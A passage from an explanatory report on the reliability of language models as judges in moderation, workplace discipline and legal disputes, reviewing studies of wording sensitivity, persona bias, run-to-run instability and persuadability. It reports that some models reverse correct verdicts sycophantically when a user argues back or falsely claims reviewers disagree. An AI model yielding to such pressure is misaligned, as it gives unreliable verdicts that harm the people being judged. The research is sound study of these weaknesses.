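These four models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a leading model is unlikely to choose (B) regardless of the content. Hu put two of OpenAI's commercial models on his leaderboard but left them out of the letter test. The best evidence on stronger models comes from a related task. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave models a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe.

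Their design addresses two weaknesses of the Spotify experiment. Three annotators had to agree that each supposedly equivalent rewrite kept the same duties, scope and exceptions, among other things. The researchers also reran the identical prompt to measure how often verdicts changed anyway, and subtracted that rate. In the table, the three middle columns show changes above that rate, so a negative figure means fewer changes than in a plain rerun. The last column shows all changes, without this subtraction, after a deliberate switch from a strict policy to a lenient one.

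| Model | Changes on a plain rerun | Sentences restructured | Synonyms | Exceptions moved to the front | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

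The first four are cheap models of the kind operators use for bulk judging, and three of them changed a noticeable number of verdicts when the only edit was to gather the exceptions at the top. This matters for codes of conduct, which are full of exceptions. The new verdict is not necessarily worse. In one case, a judge called an agent's behaviour unsafe even though the agent had correctly refused an illegal request, and stopped doing so once the exceptions were moved, which suggests that the first verdict was mistaken.

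In tests by Weng and colleagues, the lenient policy, which replaced phrases such as "any violation" with "clear and significant violations", changed at least 32% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, as it should have. Rewrites that kept the policy's meaning changed at most 10.4%. These results don't support the paper's claim that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength.

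GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier-scale model in the test, showed no effect from equivalent rewrites. The researchers still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts came on clear-cut cases under equivalent rewrites. But it changed its verdicts just as often when the prompt stayed the same, so the rewording probably didn't cause those changes.

However, an employer can't rely on someone else's test. When the researchers switched to a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the steadiest of the four cheap models to the least steady. They also warn that they have not tested policies with hundreds of clauses.

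### Giving the moderator a political identity

Many moderation prompts begin by giving the model an identity, often "an expert content moderator". Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested how a political identity affects moderation. They had six open models answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 fictional characters. For each model, they picked the 400 characters with the most extreme answers, 100 from each corner of a chart with left–right and authoritarian–libertarian axes. The models then judged thousands of statements and memes as those characters.

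Giving Llama-3.1-70B a character hardly changed its accuracy on 10,000 statements, which was 78.0% without one and averaged 78.3% with one. Accuracy differed little even between opposite political corners, at 78.9% for the authoritarian right and 77.9% for the libertarian left. But the model identified 73.8% of the hateful statements with right-wing characters and 83.5% with left-wing ones.

The published rates imply that, out of 10,000 statements, the libertarian-left characters flagged about 520 more than the authoritarian-right ones. Roughly 200 of those were hateful and 300 were not. The additional correct flags offset most of the additional false ones, so total errors rose by only about 100, or one percentage point of accuracy. A platform could reasonably prefer either kind of character, but it could not choose between them by looking at accuracy.

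The larger models also took sides. On 688 Reddit posts that people had labelled as hateful towards a political group, Llama-3.1-70B gave these results:

| Target of the hateful post | Flagged by left-wing characters | Flagged by right-wing characters |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |

In the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, the characters did not favour their own side. The left-wing characters flagged more posts whatever the target. The University of Queensland's press statement about the study, *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), says the larger models judged "criticism" of their own side more harshly. That is a little misleading because every post in this test was labelled as hate speech, so the experiment cannot show how the characters would treat ordinary criticism.

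The characters were extreme by design and the models are open ones from 2024 and 2025, so the effect may differ in size with milder instructions or newer models. On 41% to 48% of the 10,000 statements, at least one of the 400 characters disagreed with the rest. One dissenter in 400 is weak evidence that a model is unreliable, but an operator who wants a particular verdict needs only one character that gives it.

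### Choosing a wording for its results

Suppose an employer tests two wordings of its code of conduct on 2,000 staff messages that people have already labelled. Forty of these are acceptable messages from employees who have complained about safety. Under wording A, the model makes 400 mistakes, including flagging 4 of those 40 messages. Under wording B, it flags 24 of the 40 but makes 20 fewer mistakes on the other messages, so the total is still 400. Accuracy is 80% under both wordings, but the false-alarm rate for employees who complained rises from 10% to 60%.

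The employer can find such a wording by trial and error. It can ask a model for thirty versions of the code, run them all, discard the inaccurate ones, and keep whichever is hardest on the complainers. At the prices Majumdar and colleagues paid, 60,000 judgements would cost between 240 and 960 dollars. The employer can then truthfully say that it uses one fixed prompt for the whole staff, that the prompt states the company's policy, and that no tested version was more accurate. This is selective justification at an earlier stage, because the employer chooses the rule's wording for its results before any case begins. Using the same prompt for every record doesn't protect staff if the employer wrote it with certain people in mind.

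Changing the model can have a similar effect. On Hu's leaderboard, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-5.4-mini are both about 86% accurate, but Qwen2.5-32B flags 19% of acceptable items and GPT-5.4-mini flags 10%.

An operator can also do this unintentionally by editing a prompt until the flagged posts "look right", much as Castillo planned to fine-tune her requests.

These experiments compared a handful of policy versions rather than searching for a wording that would hurt a chosen group while accuracy stayed level, so they probably understate what a determined operator could find. Better models do seem to leave less room for this. If GPT-5.6-sol is typical, the operator of a frontier model would gain little from cosmetic edits and would have to change the policy's meaning, by softening a threshold or assigning a character, which a reader could spot by comparing the two versions. With cheaper models, moving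 the exceptions might be enough, and few readers would question that. Palla and colleagues note that teams may not document such small edits because recording every one is a burden, so they propose a log of prompt changes.

*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a way to keep a policy's wording from affecting the verdict. Its system keeps a library of labelled posts and decides each new post by a vote among those similar enough to it. When the policy changes, staff relabel these precedents. The operator has no prompt to adjust, but somebody still picks the precedents. That choice matters at least when a language model makes the decision from examples, as in another of the Bluesky experiments. Ten models wrongly flagged 13.6% of acceptable random posts when the examples were typical violations, and 28.7% when the examples were the past cases most similar to each new post.

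## When models cite different rules for the same post

An operator that switches models can get different verdicts under the same policy, and the rules cited for those verdicts may change too. In their September 2026 study of Bluesky, Majumdar and colleagues gave several models the same policy and compared the models' verdicts and the rules they cited.

### How the policy became 177 rules

The researchers assembled the policy from three kinds of text.

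| Part | Rules | Words | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 11 | 242 | A one-sentence definition of each label, such as "rude" or "threat" |
| Rationale | 88 | 1,574 | Bluesky's community guidelines, including the kinds of expression they protect |
| Details | 78 | 1,198 | What each label covers, and its exceptions |

The researchers assembled the third part themselves because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow. They had Claude Sonnet turn the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier behind Bluesky's automated labels, into policy points. For "rude", "intolerance" and "threat", the labels that people apply, they borrowed phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. The policy is realistic, but a verdict that looks wrong under it might be right under Bluesky's real rules.

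Each model received the policy and a post, including any images, and chose a single label, which could be "no moderation". A follow-up message then asked for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy. The explanation was to state only the justification for the conclusion, without the model's reasoning or any alternatives it had considered. The citations therefore came after the verdict, as ChatGPT's explanations of the grants did, and may not show what caused it.

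The researchers collected citations for 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, spread evenly over nine kinds of harm. They chose these posts because the models disagreed about them most.

### Similar verdicts, similar rules

Two models can agree often simply because both give the same common answer most of the time. Statisticians correct for this by calculating

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

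which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. The researchers measured decision consistency with one version of this formula, Gwet's AC1. Two open-weight models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, scored 0.78. With posts spread over about ten labels, chance agreement is roughly 9%, so the two models gave the same label to about 80% of the posts.

To measure justification consistency, the researchers counted how often each model cited each rule and compared the counts using rank correlation and a measure of divergence. Rank correlation is 1 if both models cite the rules in the same order of frequency, and divergence is 0 if each rule makes up the same share of both models' citations.

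| Models compared | Rank correlation, same verdict | Rank correlation, different verdicts | Divergence, same verdict | Divergence, different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4 and qwen3.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| gemma4 and gemini3.5 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The models cited similar rules when their verdicts matched and noticeably different ones when they did not, but the counts pool all the posts. If one model cites rule 1 for the first post and rule 2 for the second, and another model does the reverse, their counts are identical even though they never cited the same rule for the same post. The high correlations are encouraging, but they don't establish that the models justify their verdicts consistently on individual posts.

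The correlations also drop partly because each label has its own definition. A model that calls an image "porn" will usually quote a different sentence from one that calls it "sexual", and many of the disagreements were of this kind. Disagreements where one model called a post rude and the other called it safe are more revealing.

### A definition and its exceptions

The policy defines rude content as crude or disrespectful language "without constructive purpose". It exempts harsh content that contains substantive criticism, and crude language that isn't an attack on a person or group. When gemma4 labeled a post rude and qwen3.5 labeled it safe, gemma4 more often cited the definition and qwen3.5 the exceptions.

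One such post called a public figure weak, a low life and useless. The model gemma4 classified these as personal attacks with no constructive substance, while qwen3.5 classified the post as harsh political criticism, which was allowed. The gemma4 reading seems better, since the post contains insults and hardly any criticism, but both models quoted real provisions.

A second post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball. Gemma4 classified it as a threat under a rule against promoting violence. Qwen3.5 judged it safe and quoted exceptions for vigorous debate and substantive criticism, which belong to the rules on intolerance and rudeness. The threat rule has its own exception for hyperbole and dark humour, which would have suited the post better, but the quotations in the paper do not include it.

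qwen3.5 was not always the more lenient model. When another post said of a government, "Kill it with fire!", qwen3.5 classified it as a threat, while gemma4 classified it as permissible political commentary. An operator could not predict from the first two posts which model would be more lenient on the third.

For every disagreement between these models, two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision and which had cited better support in the policy for its decision. For each question, they could choose gemma4, qwen3.5, both or neither. The researchers measured the two raters' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which uses the formula above and estimates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer. Kappa was 0.27 for decisions and 0.25 for policy support. If chance agreement was 40%, for example, a kappa of 0.27 means that the raters gave the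 same answer in 56% of cases.

The raters found some disputes easier than others. When the models split between "sexual" and "porn", the raters preferred gemma4's decision 89% of the time. When the split was between "rude" and "safe", they agreed on which model had the better policy support in 60% of cases, but on which had the better decision in only 40%. Even people who knew the policy well often could not settle which verdict was right, so an accused person cannot show that a verdict was wrong just by finding a model that disagrees.

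### When only the rule changes

Models can also go wrong in the opposite way, by giving the same verdict under rules that require different ones. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this by giving a model the same text several times, each time with a different rule. They used three rules:

- under the appearance rule, a text is unsafe if sensitive language is explicit, severe or dominant;
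- under the intention rule, it is unsafe if the author endorses or encourages harm;
- under the demonstration rule, it is unsafe if it contains usable instructions or details that someone could imitate.

A question about how to kill someone and get away with it breaks the intention rule in their scheme but not the demonstration rule, because it asks for instructions without giving any. Llama-3.1-70B labeled it unsafe under both rules.

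To create an answer key, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording, support for the act described and step-by-step detail. GPT-4.1 did not see the rules. The researchers then applied fixed thresholds to the scores to get the correct verdict under each rule. They call this scoring scheme DECO, for Diagnostic Evaluation of Content.

The table covers the intention and demonstration rules on four collections of text. Each cell gives the share of texts for which the model got both verdicts right, first for texts where the verdicts should be the same and then for texts where they should differ.

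| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | Toxic-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99% / 25% | 98% / 34% | 91% / 47% | 24% / 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% / 29% | 98% / 39% | 85% / 53% | 59% / 17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% / 28% | 94% / 22% | 83% / 38% | 43% / 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% / 31% | 65% / 29% | 71% / 24% | 56% / 15% |

Where the verdicts should differ, a model that ignored the rule and judged only the text would score 0%, and one that tossed a coin for each verdict would score 25%. Only two of the sixteen figures exceed 40%.

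Mistakes in the answer key cannot explain scores this low. Five people checked 200 texts, with extra weight on those where the intention and demonstration rules conflict. Their majority verdict matched the key in 84% of cases under the intention rule and 98% under the demonstration rule. If errors under the two rules are independent, a perfect model should still score about 82%.

The models had some general ability to apply the rule. On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right for 80% of texts where the appearance and demonstration rules conflict. The models had the most trouble with two rules that both concern serious harm but require different evidence of it. None of the four models is current, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that clearer prompts might help.

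Rules in a code of conduct often require proof of different things. Suppose Dana's manager asks a model whether Dana's message about the rota breaches section 4.2, on respectful communication, and then asks separately whether it breaches section 7.1, on harassment. Harassment requires repeated conduct aimed at a person, and Dana sent one message about a rota. If the model answers "breach" both times because it finds the tone hostile, the manager can report whichever breach carries the heavier penalty. The verdict under section 7.1 would then show that the model disapproved of the message, but not that anyone had established the elements of harassment.

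Giving the model the whole list of rules might help it put the message under the rule that fits best, but finding the right rule is also hard. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to decide whether comments in large online communities broke a rule, and which one. At its higher reasoning setting, and seeing only the comment, it found the exact rule for 41% of the violating comments and correctly cleared 69% of the others. These average to 55%, while always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%. Another system, Jev, improved from 37% to 62% at finding the rule when it was given past decisions.

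### Seven systems without a shared policy

The Bluesky models worked from the same text, but Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems without giving them any policy or definition of hate speech. They created about 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a stock phrase, often adding a call for hostility or harm. Roughly 380,000 of the sentences were positive or neutral.

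The systems gave very different scores to identical sentences. Hostile sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 out of 1 on Mistral's moderation endpoint, an online service that scores text, and 0.42 on OpenAI's. These gaps make the verdicts seem to conflict more often than they do, because each service has its own cut-off. Mistral's service flags scores above about 0.63, and OpenAI's appears to flag scores from about 0.40, so a score of 0.5 would count as acceptable on Mistral's and hateful on OpenAI's.

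The positive sentences give a cleaner comparison. For praise of white nationalists, Mistral's endpoint gave scores above 0.99 and OpenAI's gave 0.02. If these are averages, at most 3% of the sentences fell below Mistral's cut-off and at most 5% reached OpenAI's. The choice of service therefore decided the verdict for more than nine in ten. Either verdict is defensible under some definition of hate speech. Leaving the definition out, as Justin Fox did with DEI, lets each system apply its own.

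The systems were also more consistent when the target was race, gender or sexual orientation than when it was education, class or an interest group. A company that wanted to protect one of the latter groups, or to leave it unprotected, could do much of that through its choice of vendor. Fasching says in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* that Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use. A user who loses a post therefore can't tell whether another likely system would have allowed it.

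Newer models have since replaced the four general-purpose ones in the study (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large 24.11 and DeepSeek V3). The other three systems, the two endpoints and Google's Perspective API, are services whose owners can change the underlying model. The researchers accessed OpenAI's endpoint as "omni-moderation-latest", a name that does not fix a version. The exact scores are therefore mostly of historical interest, but judgments can also differ between versions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing a judge can change how items rank against each other, as well as raise or lower all the scores. Newer judges were not predictably stricter or more lenient. An employer that upgrades its model may therefore reverse some verdicts on the same conduct.

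### Do human moderators agree more?

Defenders of automated moderation can reply that people disagree too. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* acknowledges that reviewers' judgements can vary if a policy is not prescriptive enough, although in theory two reviewers should always make the same decision. A fair comparison requires people and models to judge the same posts by the same standard.

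In the Bluesky study, two authors independently labelled the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated and disagreed on 163 of them, or 16%, compared with about 20% for gemma4 and qwen3.5. (The final human labels also mark 163 of these posts as safe, which may be a coincidence or an error in the paper.) The authors had practised together on 100 posts and written down how to handle difficult cases, which gave them an advantage over the models, though they were not professional moderators.

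In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), Bluesky's own moderation service and two of the researchers judged whether posts were rude, and any two of the three agreed on 83–92% of posts. The models agreed with the service on 84–91%. On these two comparisons, models given a written standard disagree about as much as people do.

The seven systems in Fasching and Lelkes's study had no written standard, so the right comparison is with people giving their own opinions. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judging Arabic Facebook posts reached a kappa of 0.37 when they relied on personal opinion and 0.52 when they applied Facebook's written standards. They agreed more with written rules but still often disagreed. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a similar kappa of 0.50 for hate speech on Twitter. These figures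 aren't directly comparable with the systems' scores, and Fasching and Lelkes are now collecting human judgements for a proper comparison.

Reddit's moderation logs are a much larger record, but a poor baseline for human disagreement. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million actions in 24 communities and found that about 14% belonged to cases in which moderators had taken opposing actions. Bots took part in nearly half of these, so disputes between humans alone account for about 7%. But moderators usually don't revisit old cases, as *Venire* (2024) points out, and a second look is probably more likely when somebody suspects a mistake. Neither percentage therefore measures how often two people would disagree if both reviewed every comment.

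The logs show that some cases are hard for both people and models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama 70B scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had not disputed among themselves and 0.51 on cases that they had. Some of the disagreement between models therefore comes from the posts, and a better model might not remove it.

There is less evidence on whether people cite the same rules. In *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2023), three annotators reviewed 4,583 comments that moderators on Twitch, a live-streaming site, had already acted on. The annotators only had to say which of 15 kinds of rule each comment broke, and could choose more than one. All three gave identical answers for about 40% of the comments, so an average pair matched exactly on between 41% and 60%. Seeing the preceding chat barely changed the rate of identical answers, but the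 share of comments for which the annotators chose at least one rule in common rose from 54% to 75%.

These annotators knew that a moderator had acted and still often gave different reasons, so inconsistent justification is not unique to models. Whether models are more or less consistent than people is unknown. Majumdar and colleagues report pooled citation counts, not how often two models quoted the same rule for the same post. GPT-5.2's 41% looks similar to the human figures, but the model also had to decide whether a comment broke any rule at all. Records of human moderation are often no help, since Reddit's logs contain an interpretable reason for only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments.

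Even if people and models disagree equally often, an operator can exploit the models' disagreements more easily. A manager who dislikes one HR officer's finding can ask another officer, but the first knows what she found and may object. The same manager can put a case to gemma4 and qwen3.5 in a few seconds and delete the answer he doesn't want. On posts like Bluesky's, that would give him a choice of labels about one time in five, each with a quotation from the policy. Often the choice would only be between neighbouring labels such as "sexual" and "porn", but sometimes it would be between finding a breach and finding none.

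## Legal disputes put to models twice, reworded or argued harder

A manager with only one model can still get a second opinion by asking it again. Most of what researchers know about the effect of doing so comes from legal disputes. Courts publish thousands of them, with the facts and both sides' arguments, and a split among the judges marks a dispute as hard.

Lawsuits and conduct cases both require someone to decide whether a general rule covers particular facts, but lawsuits are easier for a model in some respects. Both parties get to argue, the question is usually narrow, and the law has ways of settling which of two rules prevails. In a conduct case, the model normally receives only the employer's account, and the employer chooses which provision to ask about. However, researchers often pick disputes that divided a court, and most conduct cases are probably less evenly balanced. The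 results therefore apply mainly to borderline cases, where asking twice is also most likely to help.

### The same question, twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model summarize each in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. They also had it change the names, because the real cases were almost certainly in the models' training data. They then sent every question to three leading models of the time 20 times, in identical wording, with the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, set to 0.

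| Model | Questions on which the 20 answers were not unanimous | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also tried o1 itself on 50 of the questions. It wavered on 28% of them, though OpenAI fixes its temperature at 1.

These figures count the questions on which a model's 20 answers were not all identical, so a second request to GPT-4o would change the winner less than 43% of the time. If a model names one party 19 times and the other once, two new runs will disagree only about 10% of the time, and GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions close to that split. The count also misses some instability, because a model that names the same party in 90% of runs still has a 12% chance of giving 20 identical answers.

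A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed because they gave different weight to the arguments or interests. In one dispute about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question varied between runs. Someone who wants a particular result can therefore keep only the run that reached it and still have a sound opinion to support it.

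All three models gave inconsistent answers on 24 of the 500 questions, about twice as many as expected if their inconsistencies were unrelated. Some disputes are hard for every model, but on most of the questions where any model was inconsistent, only one was. An employer therefore could not reliably find one model's risky cases by checking where another model is inconsistent.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee one answer

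A language model gives every possible next word a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word. At temperature 0, it takes the word with the highest score instead. The same text should then always produce the same answer, provided the scores are exactly the same each time.

A model may not give the same answer when it gets the same dispute twice in identical words, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A commercial service spreads its work over many chips, and the order of the additions can depend on which server takes a request and how busy it is.

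Such differences are tiny and matter only when two words have nearly equal scores. But once one word changes, every later word depends on it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked the models to think step by step, so each answer was a long analysis with many places where two runs could diverge. They list rounding and differences between servers as possible causes, but cannot test these explanations on models that only the companies can inspect.

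Lowering the temperature does make a model's answers more repeatable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, going from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. But if two conclusions are nearly tied, an extra comma in the facts could change the answer as easily as a rounding error could. Repeating the original request would never reveal this, even if the model answered it the same way every time.

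### Newer models are steadier, but not fixed

The models in the 2025 test are long out of date. The closest thing to a rerun is *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which used 15 split decisions from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales, including five from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection. Given only the facts and the legal question, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave their usual answer in 89–97% of runs. Two small models did so in only 71% and 72%. These are percentages of runs, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier figures, which are percentages of questions.

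Newer models also change some answers on less contentious work. When *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) repeated 90 requests to label legal documents, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each changed four labels. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) is closer to judging under a code of conduct, because its models apply written rules to customer-support conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.97 over three identical requests and GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.74. Models from different companies agreed less, scoring 0.71 with the rules in English and 0.55 with them in Korean. A manager who wanted a different verdict on those cases would usually have a better chance of getting one by switching models than by asking the same model again.

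### Nine ways to ask whether John is covered

The American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered installing a trampoline. Courts often read a text as ordinary speakers would, and Newsom reasoned that models could help because they are trained on so much ordinary writing. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Prompting from the bench*, using 138 hypothetical insurance claims and 15 models.

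They asked about each claim in nine ways. In the plainest version, they asked whether John was covered, "yes or no". In others, they reversed the order to "no or yes", offered options A and B, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that John was covered, or that he was not.

All nine versions produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim. Adding "not" to the statement that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was asked to agree or disagree with caused a 46-percentage-point shift in the share of claims it judged to be covered, after allowing for the reversed meaning of "yes".

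The test makes the models look less reliable than they would be in ordinary use. Some of its wording, such as "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", is hard for people too. By the published counts, the plain question gave the minority verdict in 9% of combinations, while "do you disagree that John is covered?" gave it in 61%. GPT-4 reached the same verdict on at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 claims. The researchers also took each verdict from the probabilities of the model's first word, so the models could not reason before answering. Most of the models were small, and three of them gave the same answer to all 138 claims. Purushothama and colleagues report a follow-up by other researchers in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in wording.

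A steady answer can still be a poor guide to ordinary meaning. More than 1,300 Americans had judged the same claims, with about 30 people judging each one. GPT-4's answers to the plain question tracked their views best, accounting for 60% of the variation in how many people thought a claim was covered (R² = 0.60). With the most favourable cut-off, GPT-4 matched the majority on 83% of claims, while always answering "covered" would have matched it on 61%. When a sculptor filled her bathtub with paint and it leaked through the floor, GPT-4 strongly favoured treating this as an "escape of water", but only 17% of people did. GPT-5 also matched people poorly in the follow-up.

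Purushothama and colleagues warn that people with an interest in the result could go "prompt shopping", varying the question until they get the answer they want. To avoid notice, they would have to rely on changes that look innocent, since "Do you disagree?" would look strange in a personnel file. The effect of such changes depends on the dispute. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) re-examines an experiment by the law professor Jonathan Choi, who used 2,000 rephrasings of each of five contract disputes. GPT-4.1's verdict flipped in at most 3% of the rephrasings for two disputes, 2–9% for a third, and roughly 30–50% for the other two.

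The same paper offers a defence of the models. In Choi's data, a typical person's answer was 21–23 points from the average human answer and GPT-4.1's was 19.7 points away, so the model was about as good a guide to public opinion as one member of the public. But someone looking for a particular answer can put a question to a model 2,000 times and keep the reply that suits them best, which they could not do with one person.

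### What a better advocate can do

Suttle and Lillis kept the question fixed and changed the quality of the arguments. They had four models act as advocates and write up to 300 words for each side of the 15 disputes. Each judge model then received the facts, one argument from each side, and an instruction to decide as a court would. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each should win half its cases if the quality of the argument makes no difference. For a pair of advocates that win m₁ and m₂ of n cases, they define the judge's persuadability as

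|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the result is 0.25, the distance between its win rate and one half.

Across all pairs of advocates, the better one won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The first column of figures below shows the pairing with the widest gap, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o. The last two columns show the results when a model decided without any arguments and then received only an argument for the losing party, either in a new request or as the user's reply to its verdict.

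| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate | Verdicts changed by reversing the parties' order | Changed by a one-sided argument, fresh request | Changed by a one-sided argument, as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro after the first column) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
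| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano was bad at telling a strong argument from a weak one, which is the only reason it looks the hardest to persuade in the first column. Reversing the order of the parties changed most of its verdicts, and almost any argument persuaded it when there was no opposing argument.

Suttle and Lillis conclude that order matters beyond ordinary run-to-run variation, which is clear for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but doubtful for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compare the share of verdicts that changed when the order was reversed with the share of runs that depart from a model's usual answer, but two runs can disagree almost twice as often as either one departs. If a model gives its usual answer with probability c, two independent runs disagree with probability 2c(1 − c). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, c was 0.97, so repetition alone should change at most 6% of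 verdicts, far fewer than the 18% that changed after the reversal. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, c was 0.92, so repetition alone could change up to 15%, more than the 11% that changed.

The one-sided tests are closest to a disciplinary case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly resisted an argument in a fresh request but gave way more than half the time when the same argument came as a reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, since in a conversation the argument looks like the user's own opinion. GPT-5.1 held to its first verdict slightly more firmly when the argument came as a reply. If a model has just cleared Dana, a manager could therefore get some models to change the result by arguing back in the same chat.

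A person may not even need an argument to change a model's verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine models on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic, using items on which models were likely to be uncertain. It reports that repetition and other trivial changes altered 2–9% of verdicts, while a false claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed, repeated over ten turns, altered 19–71%, depending on the task. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest verdicts under trivial changes, at 2%, but changed 44% under sustained pressure. An employer who tests a model only by repeating questions would miss this weakness.

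Most of the changed verdicts in the Meta study went from right to wrong, partly because a judge that starts out mostly right has few wrong verdicts to correct. Still, the claim about the reviewers contained no information about the text, so it gave the judge no good reason to change a verdict.

### When a judge should change its mind

A good judge can be moved by argument. Suttle and Lillis point out that the right to a hearing requires a decision-maker who is open to persuasion. Dana would want to be able to reverse a verdict by pointing to the clause that protects good-faith comment on working conditions.

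An argument can persuade a judge by raising a new point, such as an overlooked clause, or just by making the same points in better prose. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the two by giving an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case and pitting it against the same model without the summary. The advocate with the summary won between 51% and 68% of cases in each of the eight match-ups. Content therefore affects the outcome, though usually not much in this test, perhaps because the advocate without the summary had already produced most of the points.

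Other results suggest that models respond to things that lawyers do not. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed in only 100 of them on which argument was more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The advocate who made more arguments won 55–59% of cases before the Qwen models but only 43–45% before Gemini 3 Pro, so someone who knows which model will decide can tailor their arguments to it.

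In a lawsuit, the other side's lawyer can do the same. In Dana's case, the employer may have a lawyer and the best model on the market, while she has a free chatbot or no chance to reply. Suttle and Lillis say that how persuadable a model should be is ultimately a political question. For dismissals, the case for a low limit is strong, because an easily persuaded model mainly helps whichever side is allowed to speak to it.

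### Judges who never mentioned sympathy

Two experiments suggest that models follow the law more closely than human judges do. The first used an appeal against a war-crimes conviction that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. Each judge received one of four versions. The precedent favoured either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant had either expressed deep regret or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His attitude was not supposed to affect the legal question. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave each version to GPT-4o 25 times.

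The judges upheld the conviction more often when the defendant was unsympathetic, and precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. GPT-4o responded to precedent but not to sympathy. The gap was widest when precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, with GPT-4o upholding the conviction all 25 times and the judges about 40% of the time. But even when precedent pointed to reversal, GPT-4o appears from the published figures to have upheld about three convictions in four.

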